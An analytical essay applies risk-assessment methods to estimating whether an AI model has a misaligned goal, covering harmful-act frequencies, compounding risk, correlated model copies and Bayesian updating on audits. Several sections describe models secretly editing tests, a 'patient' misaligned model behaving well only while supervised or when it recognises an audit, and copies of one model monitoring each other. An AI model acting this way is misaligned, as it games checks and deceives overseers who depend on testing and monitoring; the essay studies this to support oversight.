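Some risk analysts would object to defining φ as a share of training runs even if the runs were cheap. Aven and Zio (2010), in *Some considerations on the treatment of uncertainties in risk assessment*, argue that the situations in a risk assessment are often unique, so an analyst who speaks of a long-run frequency has to invent "fictional populations of non-existing similar situations". The population is easy to describe for throws of a die, but Aven and Zio think such a frequency makes no sense for a terrorist attack. An explosion at a chemical plant falls in between, because one can imagine a population of similar situations but not easily describe it.

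Runs that differ only in their seeds are close to throws of a die. If the seeds are arbitrary, we have no reason to treat the seventh run differently from the eighth, which is what exchangeability requires. The successive models that a company releases are closer to the terrorist attack. Attackers choose their moment and respond to defences, and developers likewise change their recipe after each model, partly in response to what went wrong with the last one. The share of a company's past models that turned out to be misaligned would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't estimate a stable φ.

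Aven and Zio accept second-level curves where an analyst can justify a frequency. They say she should then state her uncertainty about it, because a single probability would mix random variation with lack of knowledge. In his own paper, Aven asks what the second level adds to a particular decision. His example is a liquefied gas plant near Stavanger, Norway, with neighbours living less than a kilometre away.

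He first does the analysis with single probabilities. In a simplified version of the plant, a gas release has a probability of 0.5%. If one occurs, there is a 70% probability that it won't ignite immediately, and then a 20% probability that it will ignite later, when the gas may have reached people. The probability of at least one death is 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.07%. He then treats each figure as an unknown frequency with a range around it, for example from 0.3% to 0.7% for the release, and runs a simulation. The resulting curve has about 84% of its area between 0.02% and 0.1%, and its mean is the same 0.07%.

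Aven recommends the simpler version in this case because the assessment was meant to support a specific decision at a particular time, and nobody planned to update it. He thinks the second level can be worthwhile once a plant is operating and new data keep arriving. By that standard, Carla and David's curves would be useful to a developer who intends to run the recipe again or is deciding whether to pay for extra runs as a test. Someone who has to decide today whether to release the audited model, with no more evidence coming, needs only the 2.3%.

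A deeper objection applies to all imaginary trials. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2009 that an event's probability can't be the value that its share of the results would approach if the trials went on forever. There may be no fact about how imaginary trials would have turned out. Even if there were, the share can depend on the order in which someone lists the results. An endless series of coin tosses contains infinitely many heads and tails, so someone could list two heads for every tail without running out of either, and the share of heads would approach two-thirds.

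Steeger (2024), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, replies that such a series can be used as an idealisation or as an approximation. An idealisation is a separate, imaginary system that resembles the real one in some respects, while an approximation is an inexact description of the real system. Steeger finds that Hájek's arguments are excellent reasons against using imagined frequencies as idealisations, but no reason against using them as approximations.

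Kaplan and Garrick can partly answer Hájek's objection, which applies only to their φ because they treat probability as a degree of belief. They allow φ to come from a thought experiment, but their coin example uses 10,000 tosses, which avoids the problem of reordering an infinite series. This doesn't entirely remove the worry that the imagined tosses have no definite results. But two sets of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin would usually give shares of heads within about one percentage point of each other, so "the share that 10,000 tosses would give" is definite enough for most purposes, much as Steeger's reply suggests.

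Training runs may be in a better position than coin tosses. Suppose that the seed is a number with 32 binary digits, so that there are about 4.3 billion possible seeds. If the hardware does its arithmetic in the same order each time, a given recipe and seed always produce the same model. The share of seeds that lead to a misaligned goal is then a fixed number, although nobody has worked it out, and developers could estimate it from a random sample of seeds. (Large clusters of computers often don't repeat a calculation exactly, so in practice this holds only approximately.)

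The harder problem is specifying the training recipe. Developers who supervise a run for months may stop it, change the data and restart from a saved copy. If the imagined repetitions include such decisions, the seed no longer determines the result. If the repetitions omit these decisions, they describe a simpler process than the one that produced the model. As Kaplan and Garrick held, a thought experiment is enough to make φ meaningful, provided that the analyst can say what happens in it. For a large commercial model, she may be able to do so only roughly. Littlewood and Rushby's assessors had much the same difficulty with their population of possible programs.

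### Harmful acts per use

An analyst can count what the model does instead of imagining training runs. φ is then the share of uses in which the model does something on an agreed list of harmful acts, such as editing the tests that check its code. This is an ordinary frequency, like a pump's failures per demand.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports frequencies of this kind for three models that researchers deliberately made misaligned, one with medical training data, one with financial and one with sports. Each model answered 168 prompts outside their training subjects, eight times each. Of the 1,344 answers per model, 360 (27%), 464 (35%) and 367 (27%) were misaligned. If all the answers were independent, each percentage would be accurate to within two or three percentage points. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the true margin is probably somewhat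 wider.

With those models, everybody knew about the misalignment in advance. With an ordinary model, the analyst is unsure how often it acts harmfully partly because she is unsure whether it has a misaligned goal. Suppose her credence that it does is 5%. Without such a goal, the model would still cause harm by accident, with a median frequency of once in 100,000 uses. With one, it would do so about once in 100 uses. She gives each frequency an error factor of 3. Her complete curve is

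p(φ) = 0.95 × p(φ | no misaligned goal) + 0.05 × p(φ | misaligned goal)

This distribution has two humps, one around each median, with almost nothing between them. Her credence in a misaligned goal is the area under the right-hand hump.

The chemical plant with the doubtful valve had a similar curve, and the framework handles such curves without adjustment. As with the plant, the mean is a poor summary. It is about one harmful act in 1,600 uses, which falls in the gap between the humps, and the analyst is almost certain that the true frequency is not in that gap. About 98% of the mean comes from the right-hand hump.

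This curve contains more information than the single credence. If the model passes an audit, area moves from the right-hand hump to the left-hand one. If researchers find that misaligned models act on their goals less often than expected, the right-hand hump moves to the left, even if the credence stays at 5%. An analyst who reported only the mean couldn't show which of these had happened. The curve's shape also affects how risk builds up over many uses.

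The frequency depends, however, on which uses the analyst counts. Demands on a pump are much alike, but a model with a misaligned goal might act on it only when it has an opportunity and expects nobody to notice. Even models that misbehave openly do so more in some situations than in others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes misalignment after narrow training as broad but uneven across test questions. A rate measured on one set of questions may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in actual use. φ can also change when a company gives the model access to new files, even if the weights stay the same. The analyst should specify the situation, for example "per coding task in which the model can edit the tests".

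The analyst also cannot infer the goal from the frequency alone. A model might edit a test once in 1,000 tasks because it occasionally misunderstands its instructions, or because its goal is to make the tests pass and it rarely has the chance to cheat. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that two models with the same measured rate may be misaligned in entirely different ways, and that misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability after further training. The rate of harmful acts is a proper φ, but the analyst still has to decide by other means how much area to give each hump.

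### Goals that vary with context

Both the area of a hump and the share of misaligned training runs assume that a model either has a misaligned goal or doesn't, as does the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But suppose a model edits the tests in 40% of the coding tasks where it can, and does nothing wrong when it summarises documents or gives medical information. One tester might say it has a misaligned goal, and another that it has picked up a bad habit in one kind of work. They could agree about what the model would do in every situation and still report credences of 95% and 5% that it has a misaligned goal.

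Not knowing what would count as a misaligned goal isn't uncertainty in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, because they ask people to compare the likelihood of "meaningful" statements. A racegoer can compare her horse's chances with a draw from the lottery basket because the judges will announce a winner. A tester who prefers to bet on the misaligned goal needs to know what would count as winning. Flage and colleagues report that some risk analysts consider ambiguity a separate problem from uncertainty, and think analysts have to reduce it to a workable level before they can usefully discuss uncertainty.

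Published measurements of misalignment depend on similar choices. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) scored each answer and tried cutoffs from 50 to 90 for calling it misaligned. The measured rates changed with the cutoff, although the pattern before and after training stayed the same. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that results also depend on the choice of judge. When Schreiber and Goldstein had a second AI model rescore 100 completions, it agreed only moderately with the first. Researchers can therefore say with some confidence that training made a model worse, but they have much less basis for calling the model misaligned, because that depends on a cutoff somebody has to choose.

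### A wording that tests could settle

A good test of a goal uses situations in which the intended goal and a rival goal lead to different actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a simulated world. This training rewarded reaching the coin and reaching that spot equally, so only moving the coin could distinguish the two goals. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location.

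The agent also has to remain competent, or its failure to reach the coin would just be confusion. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this condition to agents in similar small worlds by scoring them on both the intended aim and its rival, in levels that separate the two. If an agent does badly on the intended aim but well on its rival, it has kept its abilities and is using them for the wrong purpose.

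A goal should also make behaviour predictable in unfamiliar situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 simple agents that they had trained to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The training did not require the agents to choose consistently among these objects.

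For each agent, they tried to summarise its choices by giving every object a score, so that

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

An agent chooses an object that scores one point higher than another 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher 88% of the time. If an agent usually preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could describe its preferences. Brown and Young fitted the scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. Their predictions were correct about 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. In that limited sense, the agents had coherent preferences. A maze agent is far simpler than a model that writes software, but the same method would work on any choices that researchers can record.

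A tester could combine these ideas to make her claim precise. She would first name a rival aim R, such as "make the tests pass by any available means", and then state the claim as follows:

*In at least three of four listed kinds of work, the model serves R in at least 70% of the situations where R conflicts with the developers' aim, the model is able to serve either, and nothing indicates a test. Scores fitted to half of these choices predict at least 80% of the rest.*

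Requiring several kinds of work excludes a habit confined to one of them. The ability condition excludes incompetence, and the prediction test excludes erratic behaviour. The hardest condition to meet in practice is that nothing should indicate a test, since testers can't be sure what a capable model notices. But a claim can be given a credence without a quick or certain test, as long as it is either true or false. This one is, apart from some borderline cases about which situations belong on the list.

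The more precise claim concerns only one particular aim, so the tester also needs a credence for each rival aim that she takes seriously, and another for aims that she hasn't thought of. This last credence is like the extra line that Kaplan and Garrick added to the list of accidents.

The 70% cutoff is also arbitrary. It applies to a frequency, φ, which is the share of conflicts in which the model serves R. The analyst can draw a probability curve over φ for a single finished model without imagining other training runs. Her credence that the model has the misaligned goal is roughly the area under the curve to the right of the cutoff. The curve's shape determines how much the choice of cutoff matters. The table compares two invented curves. The first has 94% of its area below φ = 10%, 5% above φ = 80%, and the remaining 1% spread evenly between them. The second is Beta(1, 4), which is highest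 at φ = 0 and declines smoothly as φ increases.

| Cutoff for "has the goal" | Credence from the all-or-nothing curve | Credence from the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| Serves R in 30% of conflicts | 5.7% | 24% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 6% |
| 70% | 5.1% | 0.8% |

The cutoff hardly matters if models nearly always serve R or nearly never do, and "about 5%" is then an adequate summary. But if models vary by degrees in how often they serve R, a single credence depends as much on the analyst's cutoff as on the model, and she would do better to publish the curve.

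There isn't enough evidence yet to say which shape is more realistic. In the experiment with two seeds, Schreiber and Goldstein list ten gaps between model and control, covering the five models with at least one misaligned run. The gaps range from 0.34 to 4.42 points, and some that didn't count as misalignment are larger than some that did. Misalignment here looks more like a matter of degree, although average scores for sentence completions are only loosely related to choices between two aims. Brown and Young's agents also had preferences of varying strength. Agents that learned to seek one object and then a different one still favoured features of the first, so whether such an agent "had" its original goal would have no natural yes-or-no answer.

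## Repeated use, many copies and safe operation under one unknown

A company that releases a model will run it for months or years, often in many copies at once. The company's credence that the model has a misaligned goal does not by itself determine how the risk builds up over that use.

The AI researcher David Krueger ran into this problem in an argument of his own. He had imagined an AI system called SketchyBot that had a 5% chance of destroying the world if somebody ran it for a month. He had claimed that running it for five years would therefore destroy the world with probability

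1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

He later realised that this doesn't follow. Suppose he has a 95% credence that SketchyBot is completely safe and a 5% credence that running it for a single day destroys the world. Five years of use then carry the same 5% risk as one day, and anyone still alive after the first day knows that SketchyBot is safe.

### One fixed fact or a new draw each month

Krueger attributed the difference to the kind of uncertainty involved. He thought that aleatory risk compounds from month to month, while epistemic uncertainty about a fixed fact doesn't. People who replied to him showed that this wasn't quite right.

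One of them imagined a system whose values turn out right or wrong by chance when somebody first switches it on. The outcome is random, but there is only one draw, so a 5% risk stays at 5%. Another imagined a system with ideal goals that still fails on 1% of possible questions, though nobody knows which. The list of bad questions is fixed, but each new question carries roughly its own 1% risk, so a hundred different questions carry about a 63% risk of at least one failure. A third person identified independence as the property that matters. Krueger's calculation is valid only if the chance of disaster in one month doesn't depend on what happens in the others.

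The table applies this to a 5% risk over 60 months.

| | One draw covers every month | Each month is a separate draw |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is random | Chance sets the system's values at the start: 5% | Something may go wrong at any time, at a constant rate: 95% |
| The outcome is fixed but unknown | The system has a misaligned goal or doesn't: 5% | Unknown inputs cause disaster, and one turns up in 5% of months: 95% |

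Krueger accepted the correction but still gave considerable weight to the top right-hand case, in which a system that starts out harmless has a roughly constant chance of becoming dangerous while it runs. Someone suggested estimating the system's total lifetime risk instead, because people have better intuitions about that than about a risk per second. He replied that some systems might become dangerous only after a very long time, that people might want to run a risky system briefly, and that a risk far in the future leaves time to prepare. Those are good reasons to quote a rate, but a listener can't calculate the total risk from it without knowing how the risks in different months are related.

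Many cases fall between the two columns. Let φ be a model's chance of causing serious harm in a month, which stays the same but which nobody knows. For someone who knew φ, the months would be independent, and the chance of at least one harmful month in n would be 1 − (1 − φ)ⁿ. A tester who doesn't know φ averages this over her curve:

P(harm within n months) = ∫ [1 − (1 − φ)ⁿ] p(φ) dφ

If the curve is a single spike at φ = 0.05, the formula gives Krueger's 95% for 60 months. If it has a spike of weight 0.95 at φ = 0 and another of weight 0.05 at φ = 1, the formula gives 5% for any number of months.

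Reactor engineers do the same calculation for parts that run continuously. Apostolakis's (2006) lecture slides, *Probabilistic Calculations*, give the example of a component whose failure rate is 0.001 with probability 0.6 and 0.01 with probability 0.4. If those rates are per hour, the component's chance of running for 500 hours without failing is 0.6e^(−0.5) + 0.4e^(−5), or 37%. The average rate, 0.0046, would give only 10%.

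### A 5% credence over five years

Suppose that a tester has a 5% credence that a model has a misaligned goal. She thinks that a model with such a goal would cause serious harm in 2% of months and that one without it never would. Her curve is a simplified version of the two-humped one in the previous section, with 95% of its weight at φ = 0 and 5% at φ = 0.02. Over 60 months, the probability of harm is

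0.05 × (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) = 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%

The mean of her curve is 0.1% per month. If she reported only the mean, a colleague who compounded it over 60 months would get 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8%. That is too high, because only a misaligned model causes harm in this example and the chance that the model is misaligned is 5%.

| Months of use | Averaged over the curve | Compounding the mean |
|---|---|---|
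| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 60 | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| 240 | 5.0% | 21% |
| 1,200 | 5.0% | 70% |

The last row could represent a hundred copies running for a year, provided that the copies fail independently given φ. If one event could make them all fail together, they would count as fewer draws.

Compounding the mean never understates the chance of at least one harmful month, whatever the shape of the curve. Doubling φ less than doubles that chance, because some of the extra harm falls in periods that would have contained a harmful month anyway. High values of φ therefore raise the average chance by less than low values reduce it. The overstatement is small as long as harm is unlikely even at the high values, as in the first year of the example. Reactor analysts can usually ignore it when they use a mean frequency as the probability of an accident in the next year.

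Both calculations give the same expected number of harmful months, 60 × 0.001 = 0.06. On the tester's curve, harm is less likely to happen at all, but if it does, there are 1.7 harmful months on average, compared with 1.03 for independent draws at the mean rate. A company that cares about total damage from a repeatable harm, such as deleted files, can therefore plan with the mean. It needs the curve for a harm that can happen only once, like SketchyBot's.

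The company can also reduce repeatable harm by withdrawing the model after the first harmful month, which lowers the expected number of harmful months over five years from 0.06 to 0.035. It loses this opportunity if it runs 60 copies for one month instead. The chance of any harm is still 3.5%, but several copies may cause harm before anyone can react.

### Two parts that share an unknown failure rate

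An analyst who uses only the mean underestimates the risk when harm requires two parts to fail together, as with the two chemical plants that might share a flawed valve.

Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect for reactors in 1981, and the NRC's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, draws partly on their paper to explain it. Analysts usually estimate the failure rate of one pump from the records of all similar pumps. If that estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for the others. Engineers call this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation.

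Suppose that each pump fails on a share φ of demands, independently of the other once φ is given. The chance that both fail is again the average of φ². For a lognormal curve, its ratio to the square of the mean is

E[φ²] / (E[φ])² = exp(σ²)

where E stands for the average over the curve and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of φ. An error factor of 10 means that σ ≈ 1.40, so the ratio is about 7. If the median failure probability is one in 1,000, the mean is 2.7 in 1,000. Squaring the mean gives about 7 double failures per million demands, while the correct figure is about 50. The ratio rises steeply with the number of parts. At an error factor of 3, it is 1.6 for two parts and 3.8 for three.

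This differs from a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both pumps. Here the pumps may fail for unrelated reasons, and only the analyst's uncertainty about φ links them. The NRC tells analysts in its guidance to include both effects, because accounting for one doesn't account for the other. The two effects can also apply to different groups of parts. A common-cause group might contain the pumps in one safety system, while the uncertain failure rate applies to every pump of that type in the plant.

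Apostolakis's lectures give figures for comparing the effect of a shared unknown with that of common-cause failure, using a pair of valves in the emergency cooling system that WASH-1400 analysed. Each valve's probability of failing to open has a median of 1.9% and an error factor of 3. Squaring the mean gives a 0.056% chance that both valves fail separately on a given demand. Treating φ as the same unknown for both valves raises this to 0.088%. Apostolakis assumes that a common cause accounts for 7.5% of valve failures, which adds 0.14 percentage points. Accounting for the shared unknown therefore raises the total only from about 0.20% to 0.23%.

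It usually matters even less for a whole plant. *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) gives two reasons. Many different kinds of failure contribute to core damage, and most don't involve two parts with the same unknown rate. Analysts also replace pooled records with the plant's own data, so fewer parts rely on the same estimate. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) reports an increase of less than 10% in several plant models EPRI surveyed.

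However, EPRI calculates that, with an error factor of 10, the increase stays below 10% only if pairs of correlated parts account for less than about 2% of the total risk. The increase can be significant for accidents in which two valves rupture together and reactor water escapes into other systems. Such accidents can also drop out of the model altogether, because computer programs discard combinations of failures whose frequency falls below a cutoff. NUREG-1855 cautions that a program may discard the wrong combinations if the analyst ignores the correlation at that stage.

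### Copies of one model

Two copies of a trained model have the same weights, so either both have a misaligned goal or neither does. If the credence that the model has a misaligned goal is 5%, the probability that both copies have one is also 5%. Squaring the credence gives 0.25%, which is too low by a factor of 20. With ten copies, the probability that all are misaligned is still 5%, while multiplying the ten credences together would give about one in ten trillion.

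This matters if a developer uses one copy to check another's work. A misaligned checker might still report some harms, because it doesn't notice that they serve its goal or because the goal gives it no reason to hide them. The 5% is therefore an upper limit on the chance that a shared goal defeats the check. But the developer can't use the 0.25% figure without a reason to think the two copies would fail independently. Choi's reasons for expecting a small effect don't apply either, because a reactor depends on many kinds of equipment, whereas a company might use one model to write its code, review it and watch for suspicious behaviour.

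Two copies of a model are more likely than two unrelated models to both be misaligned, but less likely to include at least one that is. If two unrelated models each had a 5% chance of a misaligned goal, the chance that both had one would be 0.25% and the chance that at least one did would be 9.75%. For two copies of the same model, both chances would be 5%, because either both copies have a misaligned goal or neither does. For any pair, the two probabilities add up to twice the credence, so an increase in one means an equal decrease in the other. Copies are therefore safer if one misaligned system could do the damage alone, but riskier if the developer relies on one system to stop another.

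Models from separate runs of the same training recipe fall in between. Carla and David, the analysts in the previous section, both expected 10% of runs to produce a misaligned goal, but Carla's evidence was equivalent to ten runs and David's to a hundred.

| Systems in use, each with a 10% chance | Both of two misaligned | At least one of ten misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 10% | 10% |
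| Separate runs of one recipe, Carla's curve | 1.8% | 53% |
| Separate runs of one recipe, David's curve | 1.1% | 63% |
| Unrelated models | 1% | 65% |

Carla's figures are closer to those for copies because she would learn more about the other runs from the result of one. Models from different companies are probably somewhat related too, since companies use similar methods and overlapping data.

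The right-hand column also applies to a company that replaces its model regularly. If it releases ten versions, each from a new training run, the chance that at least one has a misaligned goal is over 50% on either analyst's curve. The risk stays at the original credence only while the company keeps the same model. Further training of an existing model may count as a partly new draw, depending on how much it can change the model's goals.

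### What a quiet record is worth

If a misaligned model would cause harm at a steady rate, every safe month is evidence that the model isn't misaligned. Let c be the tester's credence at the start and h the monthly chance of harm from a misaligned model. After n safe months, Bayes' theorem gives

new credence = c(1 − h)ⁿ / [c(1 − h)ⁿ + (1 − c)]

With c = 5%, h = 2% and n = 60, this is 0.0149/0.9649, or about 1.5%. The chance of harm over the next 60 months is then 1.1%, compared with 3.5% for the first 60.

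The result depends on how often a misaligned model would cause harm:

| Monthly chance of harm if misaligned | Chance of harm in the first 60 months | Credence after 60 safe months | Chance of harm in the next 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| 2% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A clean record is nearly useless for detecting a model that rarely causes harm, but such a model is also unlikely to cause any in the next five years. A model that often causes harm would probably have done so already. For a tester who starts with a 5% credence that the model has a misaligned goal, the chance of harm in the next five years is highest if a misaligned model would cause harm at a rate of just over 1% a month, and even then it is only about 1.3%. She can therefore benefit from the record without knowing the rate, as long as she is confident that the rate will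 stay the same.

In the 2% example, her probability of harm in any one month falls from 0.1% at the start to 0.03% after five years because she becomes more confident that the model was safe all along, not because the model becomes safer. Engineers also see risks that do change over time. Someone who ran computer systems for a living replied to Krueger that most failures came when new hardware or new code was first turned on. Apostolakis describes a "bathtub" curve for components, in which the failure rate starts high, falls and stays flat, then rises again as parts wear out. The number of incidents across many different models could fall either because individual models become more reliable or because companies withdraw the bad ones.

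### When the model behaves well because someone is watching

The calculation fails if a misaligned model can recognise supervision and would behave well until it ended. In the extreme case, such a model is certain to have a clean record while supervised, and so is a model without a misaligned goal. The record therefore can't help to distinguish them:

(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 5%

The credence would be the same after 600 months.

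The earlier calculation assumed that past and future months were exchangeable, meaning that their order made no difference to the tester's beliefs. That can't be true if she suspects that the model will change its behaviour once nobody is watching. She then has two unknown rates, one under supervision and one without it, and the record contains data only about the first. She can draw conclusions about the second only from a belief about how the two are related, and she is unsure how they are related.

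Suppose a tester divides her 5% credence that a model is misaligned equally between a careless model, which causes harm in 2% of months whether or not it is supervised, and a patient one, which causes no harm while supervised.

| | Credence at the start | After 60 safe months | After a very long safe record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless and misaligned | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Patient and misaligned | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
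| Total | 5% | 3.3% | 2.6% |

The safe months gradually rule out a careless misaligned model but not a patient one. After five years, the patient model accounts for about three-quarters of her remaining credence in a misaligned goal, and more supervised months can't bring that total below 2.6%.

If the company ends supervision after those five years and a patient model would act at once, the chance of harm in the following month is about 2.6%. A tester who had assumed a steady 2% rate for any misaligned model would have put it at 0.03%, more than 80 times too low. Krueger similarly thought, when discussing SketchyBot, that an absence of visible danger was some evidence of safety, but not strong evidence in an advanced system, which might be waiting for a better opportunity.

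Strategic behaviour doesn't remove the original ceiling. If only a misaligned model causes harm and its goal doesn't change, a tester who starts with a 5% credence that the model is misaligned should put the total risk of harm at no more than 5%, however long the company runs it. But almost all of that risk could fall on one day, such as when the company first gives the model unsupervised access to something important. She would then do better to measure exposure by the model's opportunities to cause harm than by months of use.

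The tester can partly restore exchangeability by checking a random sample of ordinary uses after the model has finished them. If the model can't tell which uses she will check, its behaviour in the checked uses should be typical of the rest. A model that secretly edited tests in 1% of its coding tasks would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 such checks undetected, assuming that she recognises every edit and that the edits are independent. However, the sample contains only situations that have already arisen, and a misaligned model might behave well until a new one arises, such as gaining access to the computers that store its weights. The tester could stage that situation, but the result would be informative only if the model did not detect that it was staged.

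## Whether to report more than a single credence

A tester with a 5% credence that a model has a misaligned goal must report it to whoever decides about the model's release. For one finished model, Kaplan and Garrick's curve adds nothing to the 5%, because φ can only be 0 or 1. But a 5% based on a year of research looks the same in a report as a quick guess of 5%, and a decision-maker would like to know which one she has. Statisticians, philosophers and risk analysts have suggested several ways to convey the difference, some of which replace the 5% altogether.

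### Six steps, 42 people and 5,000 simulations

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of the risk from AI. It put the chance of a catastrophe at about 15% if somebody built an AI with general human-level abilities, and would have regarded a drop to 3% as a major change. One entrant, a health economist called Froolow, argued that the risk was probably below 3%.

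Froolow started from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who broke the route to catastrophe into six steps. One step is that developers have strong incentives to build powerful AI agents, and another is that people fail to stop the agents that seek power. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of the steps and got about 5%. Froolow asked 42 people who follow the debate for their probabilities on a similar list of six steps. Multiplying their average answers gave 18.7%.

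But the answers varied widely, and Froolow wanted the result to reflect that variation. A computer picked a random person's answer to each of the six questions separately, then multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and 7.6% were above 35%.

Low answers affect such a calculation more than high ones. Six steps at 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, while raising one to 100% instead only increases it to 7.8%. Froolow concluded that "means are misleading", and summarised the 5,000 results with the geometric mean of the odds, which is found by converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back. This gave 1.6%, compared with an ordinary mean of 9.65%.

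### A single bet depends only on the mean

People who replied to Froolow mostly accepted the simulation but disputed the 1.6%. One of them described a game with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, each equally likely. A player wins $80 if both coins land heads and otherwise loses $20.

Her chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, depending on the second coin. The ordinary mean is 25%, so on average she gains 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5, and she should play. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of 9%, which would imply an average loss of $11. The 9% is the wrong number to use for this bet, because if a hundred people each played once with new coins, about 25 would win and the group would end up about $500 ahead.

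The rules of probability give her chance of winning as ½ × 1% + ½ × 49%, or 25%, even if she plays only once. A median or a geometric mean has no comparable justification. Another reply made the same point using Froolow's own results. If 7.6% of the possible worlds have a risk above 35%, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability, so the total can't be 1.6%.

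Froolow defended the 1.6% as a pooling of many people's forecasts, and some evidence suggests that the geometric mean of odds pools forecasts better than the ordinary mean does. But the forecaster whom both sides cited on this recommends the ordinary mean for averaging over models that can't all be true, and Froolow's "worlds" look much more like such models. In the end Froolow only weakly preferred the 1.6% and said that the main point was the distribution.

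The distribution has a problem too, because the simulation mixes different people's answers as though they were unrelated. Suppose that an optimist gives each of the six steps 10% and a pessimist gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for the optimist and 94% for the pessimist, with a mean of 47%. If the simulation instead picks each step's answer at random from the two people, each step averages 54.5% and the mean of the products is only 2.6%. The mean falls because many of the products combine answers from both people, and a single low answer makes a product small.

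The real respondents were less consistent than this. When Froolow multiplied each person's own six answers, the ordinary mean was 17.3%, against about 9.6% for the shuffled ones. Froolow accepted that such correlation was the biggest limitation of the analysis but thought that the general pattern would survive. (Removing the most extreme tenth of the answers at each end also raised the 1.6% to about 7%.)

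The low typical value also depends on the choice of list. Carlsmith's steps must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. Somebody could instead list six things that must all go right for people to be safe, and the same procedure would tend to produce a low typical probability of safety. Critics doubted that catastrophe requires so many separate steps.

It is also unclear what a "world with a 3% risk" is. One critic pointed out that a 10% danger can be divided in many ways that average 10%, such as an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. A division is useful if it follows something that people could find out or change. Froolow's division followed the differences between 42 people's answers, which measure disagreement, and nobody can inspect the world to learn which respondent's answer describes it.

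### When the spread affects a decision

Froolow also recommended spending more on finding out which kind of world we live in, and the spread matters for that purpose. Suppose that two testers, Elena and Farid, each have a 5% credence that a model has a misaligned goal. Their company expects to lose $100 million if it releases a misaligned model and $8 million if it withholds the model, whatever its goal. With either tester's credence, releasing the model has an expected loss of $5 million, so the company should release it.

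Like the tester in an earlier example, Elena and Farid both think there is a 10% chance that one of the scoring rules used in training was faulty. An engineer could check whether one was. Elena thinks a faulty rule would matter a great deal, while Farid thinks it would hardly matter.

| | Credence if the rule was faulty | Credence if it was sound | Expected loss if the company checks first | Value of the check |
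|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 23% | 3% | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Farid | 6% | 4.9% | $5 million | nothing |

On Elena's view, if the engineer found a fault, the company would withhold the model and lose $8 million instead of an expected $23 million. On Farid's view, the company would release the model whatever the engineer found, so it has no reason to pay for the check. If each of them reports only a credence of 5%, the company can't see this difference.

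Even here, the company needs the mean as well as the spread. Elena's most likely credence after the check is 3%, which is also her median. Suppose withholding the model cost only $4 million and there was no time for a check. A company that went by the median would release the model, because 3% of $100 million is less than $4 million. But the mean is 5%, so the expected loss from release is still $5 million, and the company should withhold the model.

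Elena would have a different pair of credences for every possible check, so when she reports a spread, she should name the question it depends on. If she reports "5%, or 23% if this rule was faulty", the company knows to investigate the rule, which it couldn't learn from "5%, but somewhere between 2% and 10%".

### Knowledge behind the number

Elena could explain all this if she made the decision herself. Flage and colleagues, who include Aven, think single probabilities may be adequate in that case, because the person who acts on the number knows what went into it. Usually, though, analysts give their figures to a politician or a manager who sees only what is written down, so Flage and colleagues want a description of the analysts' knowledge beside the number.

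They offer a simple test of how strong that knowledge is. It is weak if any of these is true: the assumptions are strong simplifications, the data are missing or unreliable, the experts disagree, or nobody understands the phenomenon well enough to model it well. It is strong if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and the models predict accurately. Otherwise it is medium.

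A credence about a misaligned goal would currently fail at least the last of the four criteria, since developers have no dependable way to infer a goal from a model's weights. The label "weak" would then be correct, but it would apply equally to a model that one person tested for an afternoon and a model that twenty people studied for a year. The proposal's treatment of individual assumptions is the part that is useful for comparing two such models.

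Flage and colleagues illustrate this with a gas leak at a process plant. The analysts assume that the gas ignites at once and calculate the expected number of deaths. They should then ask how likely a delay is, and what the number would be if the gas ignited after 30 seconds. An assumption is critical if the evidence for it is weak and departing from it would significantly raise the risk.

Elena can do the same for an audit. Suppose that she began with a 20% credence that the model was misaligned, that a model without a misaligned goal always passes, and that a misaligned one passes one time in five. After a pass, her credence is

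(0.20 × 0.2) / (0.20 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 5%

The 5% figure depends on the model not having recognised the audit. If a misaligned model would always recognise it and behave well, passing is no evidence against misalignment, and her credence is still 20%. She can report "5%, or 20% if the model knew it was an audit", so that a manager can see which assumption to worry about.

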